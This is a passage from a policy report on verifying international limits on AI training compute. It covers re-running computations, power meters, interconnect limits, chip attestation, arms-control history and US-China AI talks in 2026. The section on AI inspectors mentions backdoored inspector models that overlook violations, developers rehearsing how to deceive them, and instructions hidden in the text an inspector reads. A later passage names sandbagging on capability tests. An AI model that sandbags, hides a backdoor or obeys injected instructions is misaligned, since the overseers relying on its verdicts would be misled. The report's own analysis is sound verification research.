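Repeating a computation exactly takes some care because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The developer therefore has to record the type of chip, the software, the model's exact weights, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya notes that only the last of these changes constantly while a model serves users.

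Inspectors do not need to repeat much of the work. If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of picking at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Segments checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
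| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The chance of catching false segments depends on their share of the total and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 checks are about as likely to catch a 1% share at a huge data centre as at a small one. But 1% of a huge data centre's work is a lot of computing. At Colossus 2, which has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would be almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Inspectors there would need about 5,500 checks a year for a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

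The amount of computing each check takes depends on how finely the developer divides its records. If each segment lasted one minute, the 20-day run would have 28,800 segments, and re-running 300 of them would take about 1% of the original computing. A verification cluster of 100 H100s could do that in three weeks if it worked as efficiently as the original cluster. With ten-minute segments, the same 300 checks would take about seven months. Shorter segments take less computing to check, but the developer must be able to supply the model's state at the start of each one.

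The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If checks missed one false segment in five, the chance of detection in the first example would fall only from 95% to 91%. Honest errors are a bigger problem. If one genuine segment in 1,000 failed to match because of a hardware fault or a software bug, an honest developer would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks.

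Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but that a cheat could blame malfunctions if inspectors were too forgiving. He wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on an investigation in which the developer discloses more at each step until the cause of a mismatch is clear. He leaves the steps for others to design.

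Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wanted verification to detect a significant violation "in time to respond effectively", as Mittelsteadt recalls in *AI Verification* (2021). Inspectors who made all 300 checks at the end of each month might not discover a violation until four weeks after it began. If they instead made ten checks a day and 1% of segments were false, they would have an even chance of discovering it within a week. Finding it three weeks sooner could matter a great deal during a recursion that took only a few months.

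Cryptography might eventually make the isolated computers unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. But current proofs are slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Current proofs also can't easily reproduce the exact rounding of ordinary AI chips.

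### Measuring power and limiting traffic

Re-running samples tests the work a developer has declared, but the developer may have left something out. To check for this, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the developer keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In the 20-day example, suppose the inspectors could account for 95% of the 4.8 million chip-hours. The other 5% could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, too little for a forbidden run even under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. But three such gaps together would reach that ceiling, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps over time.

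Baker and colleagues would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a site had done. If the declared work should have needed 8 megawatts and the site drew 10, the developer would have to explain the difference. Engineers would first need to predict accurately how much power a job should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Power readings are also a weak guide to the type of work. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it hard to tell training from inference by power alone if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them.

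Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Copies of a model have to exchange updates during training but do not need to communicate when serving customers. An agreement could therefore let chips within a small group communicate freely but allow only slow connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of chips training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need to exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second with other groups, while a group serving users would need about 1 megabyte a second. In their test on two servers with four A100 chips in total, training runs sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Image generation, the most demanding inference task, peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second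 would therefore have allowed the inference but made the training impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, which lets separate groups of chips train for many steps before exchanging updates. It reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send under the limit. But the monitoring software ran on the servers it was monitoring, where a dishonest developer might alter it. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeded the limit. Future methods that need less communication could make a fixed limit ineffective.

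### Attestation by the chip

A chip could report directly on its own work through attestation, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement about the software the chip is running. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, called Confidential Computing. Attestation could also confirm that the model that inspectors tested is the one the developer trained or released.

Baker and colleagues think verification features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and their suppliers. China would have little reason to trust a statement signed by an American chip, and the United States would have similar doubts about a statement signed by a Huawei chip. Scher and Thiergart add that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, so developers might have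 to replace them.

Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would add a secure processor beside the AI chip, perhaps inside a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could check the chip's memory against the declared work or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

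### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six verification methods because every method has weaknesses. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what chips are doing | Untrusted suppliers, and some chips may need replacing |
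| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and well established | Accomplices may lie successfully |
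| National intelligence | May need no cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe that any one of these layers, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Weak layers could still be useful together. If the last three each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 78%. However, a small and loyal team could evade all three for the same reason, and the combined chance would then be much closer to 40%.

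### How ready the technology is

Governments could send inspectors to count chips now, but most of the technical methods need more work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, yet expected that a state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research had advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion about the great majority of the methods they studied, but remained hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

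In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Their plan requires simple verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked, where computers can analyse confidential records.

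More recent estimates are shorter. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya thinks his system could in principle use off-the-shelf components. He aims for governments to be able to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware, but nobody has yet met these targets.

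*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in the summer of 2026. Amodo was building a pilot that uses network taps and re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing was operating a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo gives no results for either project. The table compares them with the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin and the work that Cankaya describes.

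| Component | Largest test or pilot described | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on traffic between chips | Test on four A100s | Monitoring that a developer cannot alter |
| Taps combined with re-running | Pilot on a rack of H200s | Results |
| Exact repetition of a model's answers | A model with 4 billion parameters | Faster software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A model with 13 billion parameters on one A100 | Speed and exact rounding |
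| Using response times to tell which server holds data in its memory | None | A first demonstration |
| Isolated computers that rival states jointly control | Design only | Construction and hostile testing |

None of these tests involved anywhere near the 10,000 chips in the example, let alone the more than one million at Colossus 2. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a hashing tap, reports that Amodo assessed the engineering work its approach requires and found only four workstreams active and six not yet started. These figures are second-hand, and the categories add up to 18 workstreams although the stated total is 17.

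A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely on human inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Better chip-level controls could later reduce the number of inspections and allow the chips to be used for more purposes. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch those chips off, since it is much easier to verify that chips are off than what they are computing.

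### AI systems as inspectors

Re-running a computation shows that a model produced a particular answer, but someone has to read the answer to judge whether it broke a rule, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day, far too many for people to read. Developers also would not want foreign inspectors to read customers' messages. Hendrycks and his co-authors on MAIM hope that AI systems will take over some of the inspection.

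Researchers have built early versions. In a demonstration that Cankaya describes, Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude use data on chips' power use, memory, temperature and activity to judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. Another system, *Agentic Witnessing*, lets an AI auditor read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can reveal. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to summarise how customers use Claude. Clio can also detect coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not let its findings trigger automatic enforcement.

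Neither state would readily trust an AI inspector supplied by the other. The inspector might contain a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour, such as overlooking a certain kind of violation, that a particular input sets off. Each state could bring its own inspector, but the two might reach different findings in a borderline case even if both were working properly. Under Cankaya's rules, differing findings block the verdict and start an investigation, so borderline cases could lead to constant disputes.

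The states could instead agree on a single open model and run it on both sides' computers. If the computers repeated its calculations exactly, both sides would get the same verdict, but researchers have no mature method for ruling out a backdoor in the model. A developer could also practise deceiving its own copy of the model before an inspection. Cankaya's system partly addresses this, because inspectors can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to guess what future inspectors might notice.

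AI inspectors will also make mistakes, as the agents that helped to analyse the Hugging Face attack did. Even wrongly flagging one harmless text in 1,000 would lead to false accusations. Developers or users could also hide instructions to the inspector in the text it reads. For now, AI inspectors seem better suited to choosing what people should examine than to deciding whether a state has broken an agreement.

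### Capability, intent and research

Inspectors could know exactly how much computing went into a model and still not know what it can do. They could test the model, using the hash to confirm that they had the right one, but Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, as an open challenge.

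Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors prove that a developer stayed below a limit on the number of operations, governments need separate evidence that the limit prevents the danger they fear.

Compute records do not reveal intent either. A state might train a permitted model for its hospitals and later use it for military planning, or keep a large inference cluster in case the agreement collapses. Inspectors could detect the change of use from the records only if they could also read and understand the model's output.

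Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and an intelligence recursion could take this form. Copies of an approved model could do AI research on registered chips, and every sample would match when the inspectors re-ran it. The inspectors would find a violation only if the agreement restricted that research and they could recognise it among ordinary programming.

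Some of the research may also use too few chips to fall under the monitoring, so Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban certain research by law and enforce the ban with interviews, whistleblowers and other evidence.

Hidden data centres remain the largest gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which gives a detailed design for the taps, does not cover undeclared computing. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reply to a reader concedes that the wider system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that inspectors don't know about, and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.

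## Why states resist inspection, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of these methods can work unless governments let inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two can agree only if some level of access is enough to convince one side and still safe for the other. The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot establish whether a state is complying, and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

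To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors at a large AI data centre might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job involves. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites work for national security agencies, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

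This exposure is more dangerous under MAIM because a saboteur wants to know which site matters most and what would disable it. Satellites already show rivals where the largest sites are, so declaring those sites reveals little. But a record matching each site to a developer and a training run would help an attacker choose a target, and a plan of the network would help it do more damage. Inspections could therefore make a deliberate attack more effective, even if they also made a mistaken one less likely.

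### Military and civilian use

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else. In biotechnology, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification, although Daley notes that ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls, also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one.

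Daley places frontier computing uneasily between the two, because a training cluster is a big industrial installation with a concentrated supply chain. On the two variables, however, AI data centres seem closer to biotechnology. Their size makes them easy to find but does not show whether a bank or an army is using the chips. They are also deeply integrated into civilian industry, since one cluster may serve paying customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and military programmes.

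Governments could reduce both problems. If a rule limited the size of every training run, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Governments could also keep military work out of the declared data centres, so that inspectors would find only commercial secrets there. But the military would then need its own sites, and if the agreement exempted them, a state could use one for the project its rival feared most.

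### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never resolved these disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

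According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose that instruments picked up 50 suspicious tremors a year and that three of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 17% chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 37% chance with seven. Seven visits are better, but no calculation can show that 37% is enough and 17% is not, because that depends on what a cheating state would lose if caught and how much harm three secret tests could do.

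Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification makes the same point. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence sets the plausible range, since instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. They also sometimes exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state can muffle a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of it made the ban unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

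The same argument could arise over chips. A supporter of an agreement could quote the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, and an opponent could reply that the missing 1.5% would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Negotiators would also have to decide how large a secret run the verification system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments", demands that look technical but are meant to wreck the deal. The falling compute requirement would be a real defect.

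### How the problems reinforce one another

Daley's main claim, in August 2026, was that in AI these familiar problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival is then less certain that the state is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which revives the fear of spying.

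Better monitoring technology can make states more reluctant to accept inspection, because software that is better at detecting a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from the same records. Even dull compliance reports might reveal a laboratory's development schedule when combined with satellite images, power use and news of recruitment. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could learn from records it hands over today. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

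He argues from the history of arms control and does not measure how strong this effect would be. Part of that history is more encouraging. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built them into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Better seismology did not set off the same spiral, perhaps because a seismometer records ground movements and little else about the country being monitored. A data centre's records reveal far more about their owner, so their designers would have to deliberately limit what they disclose.

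### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

Daley calls this requirement "filterability". Inspectors should learn the fact they need without learning other secrets, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He does not think a promise by inspectors to ignore sensitive information is enough.

For the contents of a model, this looks technically plausible. In Cankaya's design, inspectors receive only hashes and the verdicts of isolated computers, and the developer can check everything that leaves the building. Three hundred yes-or-no verdicts can carry at most 300 bits of information, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up trillions of bits. An inspector who guesses that a developer used a particular public dataset could hash it and look for a match, but the developer can prevent this by adding secret random characters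 to each file before hashing it. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he says that whether a whole system could withstand a hostile state is still conjecture.

The timing of a project is much harder to protect. Suppose a developer has to declare every run above 10^25 FLOP, and does so in January, June, September and October. The gaps shrink from five months to three and then to one, so a rival could infer, without seeing any code, that the work was speeding up. The governments could blur the pattern by reporting all companies' runs together every three months. But a warning could then arrive three months late, when a six-month recursion would be half over.

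Filtering what inspectors learn cannot fully protect a state's secrets when the agreement is meant to give warning, because the fact a rival most wants to know may be the one the state most wants to hide. The methods governments could use soonest are also the hardest to filter. Inspectors counting chips in a data centre will see its layout and equipment. Systems that would reveal only whether a state is complying have not passed a test at anything close to full scale.

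Daley also wants each side's experts to test proposed systems before their governments commit to positions, and to publish how much each system detects, how much it leaks and how soon it gives warning. Joint panels could keep the most sensitive methods secret and release only their conclusions. The tests would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement came close, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable. He thinks two decades is too long to wait for this work on AI, and suggests starting with short unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.

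### Who would accept a warning

The least demanding agreement Daley considers is reciprocal warning. Each state declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to stop training. Even this may not suit a state that is ahead. If a lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, a warning gives the rival a chance to catch up or interfere.

A simple comparison shows when a state would gain. Let V be the value of pulling decisively ahead in secret, and q the chance that the state would do so without the agreement. Let S be the harm if its rival pulled ahead in secret instead, and r the chance of that. Let m be what the state would save because it no longer had to prepare for a surprise. If warning prevents surprises on both sides, the state should accept it when

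rS + m > qV

Suppose V and S are both 100. A leader that puts q at 30% and r at 5% would accept only if m were above 25. A trailing state that puts q at 5% and r at 30% would accept even if m were zero. Two states that each put both chances at 15% would both accept if m were above zero. If V and S were only 20 because a lead would not last, the leader in the first example would accept only if m were above 5.

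This fits Daley's view that reciprocal warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. But two governments can each believe they are ahead, and then both may refuse. Under MAIM, a leader would have another reason to accept, because it is the more likely target of a mistaken attack.

American officials currently speak as if the United States is ahead in AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to the Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. VOA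 reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China's position also complicates any talks, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not announced any agreement to inspect data centres, count chips or declare training runs.

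The current talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and science officials handled an earlier round. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators are now the main coordinators on AI, and the talks will probably lean towards export controls and model governance. Trade teams meet often, which makes them a fairly stable channel, but relying on them may also tie progress on AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips.

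Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Bessent proposed a mechanism for notifying the other side of incidents affecting national security. According to Deschide.md's *SUA şi China vor deschide un ”canal de comunicare” dedicat incidentelor AI*, he thought it very important for the two leading AI powers to move from opacity towards transparency. Although he proposed only notification, no American official came closer to the aim of verification in these months.

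ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that both governments published after the summit. Both texts include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text uses the term "SI" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

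In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the agreement's incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also limited what the dialogue could become. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would presumably count an inspectorate with authority over American data centres as such a drift.

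### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's content in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings, with a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

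On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The new rule may slow Chinese developers, but Washington could also lose information about their work if they move it from those data centres to Huawei chips in China.

The presidents met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Only the second commitment is limited to major actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's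 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua account in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a more general aim.

Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would be extremely hard to verify, because the evidence that an officer approved a strike would be in military command systems, which are among the last places either country would open to the other. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply with it fully while carrying out an intelligence recursion.

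It is less clear what happened to the exchange due in November. Neither AsiaOne nor Mint's Bloomberg report, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describes a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. On the day the presidents met, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to define the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

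Trump has made conflicting statements about AI regulation. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". These remarks could make it hard for Chinese officials to judge what Washington would accept.

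### What China has said it wants

Beijing is more favourable to international governance, at least in public. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their own AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary by the state-run news site China Economic Net, expresses hope that the dialogue will let the two countries assess risks jointly and misjudge each other less.

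None of these statements includes an offer of access to Chinese data centres or a request for access to American ones. A government can support a UN role without supporting intrusive inspection, and China may have more to lose from inspection in one respect, because outsiders can identify few Chinese data centres, whereas American ones already leave a long public record. If both countries declared all their sites, Washington would probably learn more about hardware than Beijing would. Beijing might gain more from access to unreleased American models, which American laboratories would be especially reluctant to give. Both sides could therefore see an exchange as a bad bargain even if its terms looked fair.

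### Incident notices and verification

An incident channel serves a different purpose from verification of AI development.

| | Incident channel | Verification of development |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | An event that one side decides to report or ask about | A declaration, a routine check or a suspicion |
| Who controls the information | The reporting state | Both sides, under agreed rules |
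| How the other side can check it | By its own means only | By inspections, records and repeated computations |
| What it shows about a secret recursion | Nothing, unless something goes wrong and the state reports it | Possibly that undeclared work is under way |

The channel could still prevent some dangerous mistakes. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Bessent has also suggested discussing how to respond to agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The two governments have much the same interest in those subjects, so each has less reason to mislead the other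 about them.

The conflict between transparency and security applies here too, on a smaller scale. A useful warning about a runaway agent would describe what the agent can do and which weaknesses it exploits, and the recipient could use both pieces of information. Paul Triolo, the China specialist whom VOA interviewed, thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

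The channel would help much less with suspicions about a secret project. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 30% chance that an American laboratory had begun a recursion, and asked Washington. Washington would say no whether or not it was true, so Beijing's estimate would stay at 30%. Now suppose Washington could invite inspectors, and would do so 60% of the time if there were no such project and 5% of the time if there were. An invitation would lower Beijing's estimate to about 3%, and a denial without one would raise it to about 50%. The invitation is informative because a guilty government would risk exposure by making it.

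If the two countries exchange methods for testing models, as Bessent expects, their experts could begin the kind of shared technical work that Daley recommends. Each side would learn what the other considers dangerous and how it measures that danger. But pre-release tests apply to models that a company intends to release, and a state would have no reason to submit a model it was keeping for its own research.
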